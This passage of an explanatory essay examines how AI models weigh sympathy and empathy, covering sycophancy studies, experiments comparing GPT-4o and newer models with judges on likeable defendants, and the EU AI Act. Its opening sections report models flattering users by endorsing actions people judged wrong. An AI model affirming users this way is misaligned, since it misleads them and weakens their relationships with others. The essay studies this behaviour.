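People already ask chatbots about quarrels like the one between the brothers. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The study included posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51 per cent of cases where human readers had largely agreed that the poster was at fault.

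The Decoder describes one of these cases, in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said the lack of bins was unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Some participants read about a conflict and imagined being the person who had asked for advice, while others discussed a conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. They trusted the sycophantic model more and were more likely to say they would use it again. A developer who rewards a model for pleasing its users may therefore train it to give worse advice.

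The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. This resembles the spotlight that Bloom objects to, since only the man talking to the chatbot gets sympathy, not his absent brother. But these results don't show that a warm tone causes sycophancy. A model can agree coldly or disagree kindly, and even the critical replies in the first type of experiment were polite.

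### What developers have tuned

Attempts to balance empathy against accuracy have mostly used examples, prompts or rewards to change how a model talks. None of the training experiments above set how much weight a model gives to anyone's welfare. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to change models' style without changing the facts, but the resulting models made more factual mistakes. Whether style and substance can be adjusted separately is still partly an open question.

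*FIGS* (2026) suggests that newer models can mostly be empathetic without becoming more sycophantic. It tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6-Astra with their usual behaviour and with two prompts. The first was neutral in tone and told the models to hold their position under pressure. It cut sycophancy the most, but the models then failed to give users appropriate validation in 8 to 42 per cent of cases. The second also told the models to hold their position, but asked them to show warmth in proportion to what the user had disclosed. With this prompt, GPT-6-Astra's sycophancy rate fell from 27.4 to 8.2 per cent and Gemini's from 64.4 to 24.9 per cent, and all four models almost always gave appropriate validation.

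Even here, the warm prompt produced 5 to 18 points more sycophancy than the neutral one. A developer who wants a warm model should probably train or instruct it separately to disagree when a user is wrong. She should also test it with users who are both sad and mistaken, because standard tests can miss the problem.

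## Whether decisions about people should respond to sympathy

A model's kind tone does not show how it would decide someone's case. Researchers have tested how language models decide by giving them legal cases that real judges had already considered and changing how likeable the people in them were. In these experiments, empathy means the weight a decision-maker gives to a person's welfare. If a likeable defendant does better than an unlikeable one on the same legal facts, the decision-maker has probably given his welfare extra weight.

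Judges are not supposed to let sympathy affect their decisions. *Heart Versus Head* (Rachlinski, 2015) notes that judicial oaths require them to put their feelings about litigants aside. Juries have had more freedom, and in 1897 a court called tears "legitimate arguments before a jury".

### One appeal in four versions

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military leader of aiding war crimes by supporting forces that attacked civilians. His lawyers argued that he was guilty only if he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. The judges had to decide whether the law required this, and then uphold or reverse the conviction.

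The researchers varied two details. Some judges read about Ante Horvat, who deeply regretted the violence and became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission after the war. The others read about Borislav Vuković, who showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal. Neither man's conduct after the war was supposed to affect the decision. Each judge also received either an earlier ruling that specific direction was unnecessary, which was a reason to uphold the conviction, or one that it was necessary, which was a reason to reverse it. Judges normally take such precedents seriously, though neither ruling bound them.

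Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, which they first released as a working paper in January 2025, gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They ran each of the four versions 25 times. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for the model, so it worked from summaries that it had written itself. They compared its decisions with those of 31 judges and 91 law students, whom Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, had tested on the same case. The published figures imply that each group upheld the conviction in these percentages of cases:

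| Precedent favours | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 40 | 91 | 100 |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 100 | 92 | 96 |
| Reversing | Sympathetic | 83 | 60 | 80 |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 88 | 61 | 72 |

GPT-4o and the students followed the precedent and treated the two men about equally. The judges, by contrast, upheld 93 per cent of Vuković's convictions and 56 per cent of Horvat's, and they were more likely to uphold a conviction when the precedent called for reversal.

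Nearly all of the judges' sympathy for Horvat appears in the first row, which covers only about ten people. A larger experiment makes the finding more believable. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) reports a similar test of 299 judges from seven countries. Precedent had a barely detectable effect, and its estimated effect was smaller than that of the defendant's legally irrelevant attributes.

It is less clear that sympathy was the cause. Horvat was a Croat and Vuković a Serb, so the versions differed in more than remorse. Posner and Saran also note that a judge might treat remorse as evidence of what a defendant had intended, though none of the judges gave this as a reason.

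None of the judges mentioned sympathy. They explained their decisions by citing precedent, the statute and policy, so someone who read only their opinions would think they had set their feelings aside. Precedent appeared in 99 per cent of GPT-4o's explanations and 61 per cent of the judges'. Three judges, perhaps because they were short of time, ruled the opposite way from their own written reasoning, which GPT-4o never did.

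### Asking a model to judge like a person

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They asked it to predict how 25 judges would vote, and in every version of the case it predicted that 17 or 18 would uphold the conviction. They also told it that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is, and that it should too. Its response mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant, and sympathy still had no significant effect on its decisions.

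Next, Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 thought experiment about trapped cavers who kill and eat one of their party. Five fictional judges with different philosophies each give an opinion on whether the survivors are guilty of murder. GPT-4o predicted that two of those judges would uphold Horvat's conviction, two would reverse it and one would be unable to decide. But when they told it to apply each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time.

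Sympathy had a significant effect under only one prompt. When GPT-4o played a legal scholar assessing the trial court, it was *more* likely to agree with the conviction of the sympathetic man. Posner and Saran say this brought the model closer to the judges, but sympathy had tended to make the judges less likely to agree with the conviction.

Posner and Saran also ran the experiment 14 more times, using GPT-4o at other settings and six newer models. In 12 of these runs, the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant at both settings tested, and GPT-4.1 did so at one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on him at one of its two settings. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed subtle cues because it worked from summaries. This is unconvincing because the cues were in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs,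 which GPT-4o received in full.

### An injured passenger

A war crimes appeal is unusual, so *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more ordinary case that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had already given to 61 federal judges. Beatrice Parker is badly injured in a car driven by her friend Gary Rodgers. A court values her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. She would receive the full amount under Nebraska law, but Kansas law then capped such damages at $250,000. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

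Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming has a firm rule that courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived. They varied the court, the place of the accident and which friend was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer.

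In all 200 runs, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each gave the answer that the experimenters considered legally correct. The judges gave it 52 per cent of the time, close to chance. Two weaker models, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1, gave it 50 per cent of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges or on any of the models.

That result is weaker than it sounds for the judges, because 61 judges were too few to rule out a large effect. Averaged over the versions, they applied the cap about 24 per cent of the time when Parker was the more sympathetic friend and 46 per cent when Rodgers was. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this gap runs from 9 points in the opposite direction to 52 points in this one.

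The judges did seem to dislike the cap. They applied it in 31 per cent of cases, although the law called for it in 46 per cent. The gap was 17 percentage points under South Dakota's standard but only 8 under Wyoming's rule. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges thought it unjust to leave a seriously injured woman with a third of her damages, and that South Dakota's looser standard gave them "cover" to avoid it. That sense of injustice is different from sympathy for a likeable person, because a judge could believe that an unpleasant victim also deserves full compensation.

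Some of these decisions may not have been mistakes. Under South Dakota's standard, the law of the shared home state is *likely* to apply, so a judge could decide that it doesn't. And in 2019, after the judges had taken part, the Supreme Court of Kansas struck down the cap because it interfered with the right to a jury trial.

### Testing for the identified victim

The court papers described Parker's injuries in gruesome detail, but they also described Rodgers, who would have to pay roughly half of the full $750,000 himself, so the judges and models were choosing between two identified people. Neither experiment compared an identified person with a larger group of unnamed people, so neither shows whether models share the bias people may have towards victims like Rokia.

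A researcher could test this by asking a model to fund treatment either for one named child, shown with a photograph and a life story, or for several unnamed children with the same illness. If the model chose the named child over three others but not over four, it would be giving her between three and four times the weight of each of the others. The researcher would then repeat the test without the name, photograph and story. If the model now chose two children over one, those details had caused the difference.

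A model might divide money impartially when it sees both appeals together, yet recommend a larger donation when it sees only the appeal for the named child. Small and colleagues' donors mostly saw one appeal at a time, so a fair comparison with people would need to show the model one appeal at a time too.

### Bias or mercy

In *Cyber-U*, Norton and Rapoport quote the columnist Jason Willick, who wrote that the war crimes experiment shows either the "manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom".

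The judges' leniency is easy to see as fallibility. Horvat's regrets did not change what he had done during the war, and a defendant who had no chance to join a reconciliation commission would have looked worse through no fault of his own. The judges also did not say what moved them. A prosecutor cannot argue against a reason for leniency that the judgment leaves out, and a higher court cannot reject it.

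The case for seeing sympathy as wisdom comes from legal realism, the view that judges decide partly by morality, policy and their sense of what is fair. The opposing view, formalism, holds that judges should apply only the law. Realists point out that lawmakers can't foresee every case, so a judge who can bend a rule can prevent a result they would have thought absurd. Posner and Saran add that this helps maintain public trust in the courts.

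Discretion can also make judges harsher. In New York, judges who set bail are supposed to consider only whether the defendant will fail to return to court, but many also consider public safety and how serious the alleged crime was. Posner and Saran describe a 2018 study in which a program predicted the risk of failing to return better than judges did, and could have reduced jailing by 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. A formalist would say that many of those defendants stayed in jail because judges had looked beyond the law.

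Posner doubts that formalism makes a good judge. In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he observed that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" *Judge AI* goes further and treats the students' similar results as decisive evidence against the view that GPT-4o was the better judge.

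That conclusion does not follow. Experienced judges are better than students at much of the job, such as running a trial or noticing that a witness is lying, but they could still be worse at ignoring a defendant's charm, just as an experienced driver may be worse than a learner at keeping to the speed limit.

Posner also gave three reasons why AI is unlikely to replace judges. First, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. Second, courts belong to a complicated set of institutions that respond to one another and to the public. Third, models learn from the "official story" in judicial opinions, which leaves out much of what influences judges. The first reason applies equally to the judges in his own experiments. The second is stronger, because voters and politicians can influence who becomes a judge. Posner said he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about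 it" when a case could go either way.

Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, describes an approach between these extremes. She tells Rapoport that if the law compels a bad result, she will "hold my nose and do it". But she may add a footnote explaining why she dislikes the result, urge a higher court to reconsider, or warn the lawyers beforehand that they would be wise to settle. She also has a limited power to "do equity", meaning to adjust the outcome for fairness where the law allows. A program could do most of this by applying the rule, flagging a result that seems unjust, and passing the case to someone with the authority to change it.

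### Could mercy be a number?

A designer might try to build in mercy by raising the welfare weight of the person who stands to lose, but this does not help a program distinguish between people who would be harmed equally. Suppose a housing office charges tenants £100 for paying their rent late, and a program waives the charge if the harm to the tenant, multiplied by a weight, is greater than the cost to the office. One tenant paid late because she was in hospital, and another because he forgot. If the charge would hurt them equally, the program must treat them the same way, and a higher weight makes it more lenient to both.

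A merciful official would probably let off only the first tenant, because she has a better excuse. Her excuse does not make the charge any more painful, so a single weight on the tenants' welfare cannot represent the difference. The designer could give the two tenants different weights, but would first have to decide which excuses justify a higher weight, and the weights would only record that judgment.

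No rule will list every good excuse. If the office wrote a rule excusing anyone in hospital, it wouldn't cover a tenant who was late because his child had gone missing that afternoon.

A language model could help here because, unlike a checklist, it can read an excuse its designers did not foresee. The office could tell it to waive the charge for any good reason, state that reason, and apply it to later tenants. To check whether the model was responding to reasons or to sympathy, a tester could write a strong excuse and a weak one, each in a flat and a moving version.
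If the model waived the charge for both versions of the strong excuse, it would be showing something like mercy, but waiving it for the moving version of the weak excuse would reward tenants for writing well.

The war crimes experiment can't settle whether models can do this, because the question was whether Horvat was guilty. Courts often consider remorse when sentencing, but it has little bearing on whether someone committed the crime. A model that ignored Horvat's regrets when deciding his guilt might still consider them when choosing his sentence.

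*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences given by models and judges. Every model tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves did, and the paper takes this as a sign that models can sentence more accurately. The average is a reasonable benchmark if the differences between judges are mostly noise. But this method counts every departure from the average as an error, so a judge who gave a shorter sentence for an excellent reason would score as badly as one who gave the same sentence after misreading the file.

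### Who sets the balance

At present, developers largely set a model's response to sympathy by default. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are general-purpose models that nobody had trained specifically to be judges. Posner and Saran think the models' strictness may come from idealised accounts of law in their training data, or from restraints that the companies added. They ask whether developers should train models to follow the law as written or as judges apply it in practice. A company's answer for a popular model could affect thousands of cases, whereas a human judge's philosophy affects only her own court.

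In December 2025, OpenAI added a setting that lets users make ChatGPT more or less warm. Such settings suit a conversation, because the person who chooses the tone is also the one who receives it. They are a poor way to control decisions about other people. A benefits officer who turned down a model's warmth would not know whether this had also made it stricter with claimants, and the claimants would have no say in the setting.

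The Swiss students in Schenk's study were more willing to accept an AI judge if empathy influenced its decisions. *In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) surveyed 320 people about AI that set, or helped to set, prison sentences or meal plans. People trusted the process more when they could find out how the model reached its decisions and how its developers had trained and tested it. The survey did not cover whether AI should show mercy, but its results suggest that people would want to know how a merciful program decided whom to spare.

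Formal rules deal mainly with other matters. IEEE 7014-2024, a voluntary standard from the engineers' association IEEE, sets out ethical practices for designing and using systems that identify, respond to or simulate emotions, which it calls "emulated empathy". It does not set a level of empathy that these systems must reach.

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets the ban in its guidelines as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, but not from the content of written text. An employer can't use software to detect distress in an employee's voice during a disciplinary hearing, even if the aim is to treat her more gently. The ban does not prevent the employer from using software that takes into account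 a letter in which she explains that her father is dying.

The ban limits how a machine may use cognitive empathy, but does not regulate how much the machine should care about what it learns. The Act also classes AI that helps judges to interpret the law and apply it to facts as high-risk, and its preamble says that people must make the final decision. Neither the Act nor the IEEE standard requires anyone to measure how much weight a program gives to the welfare of the people it judges.
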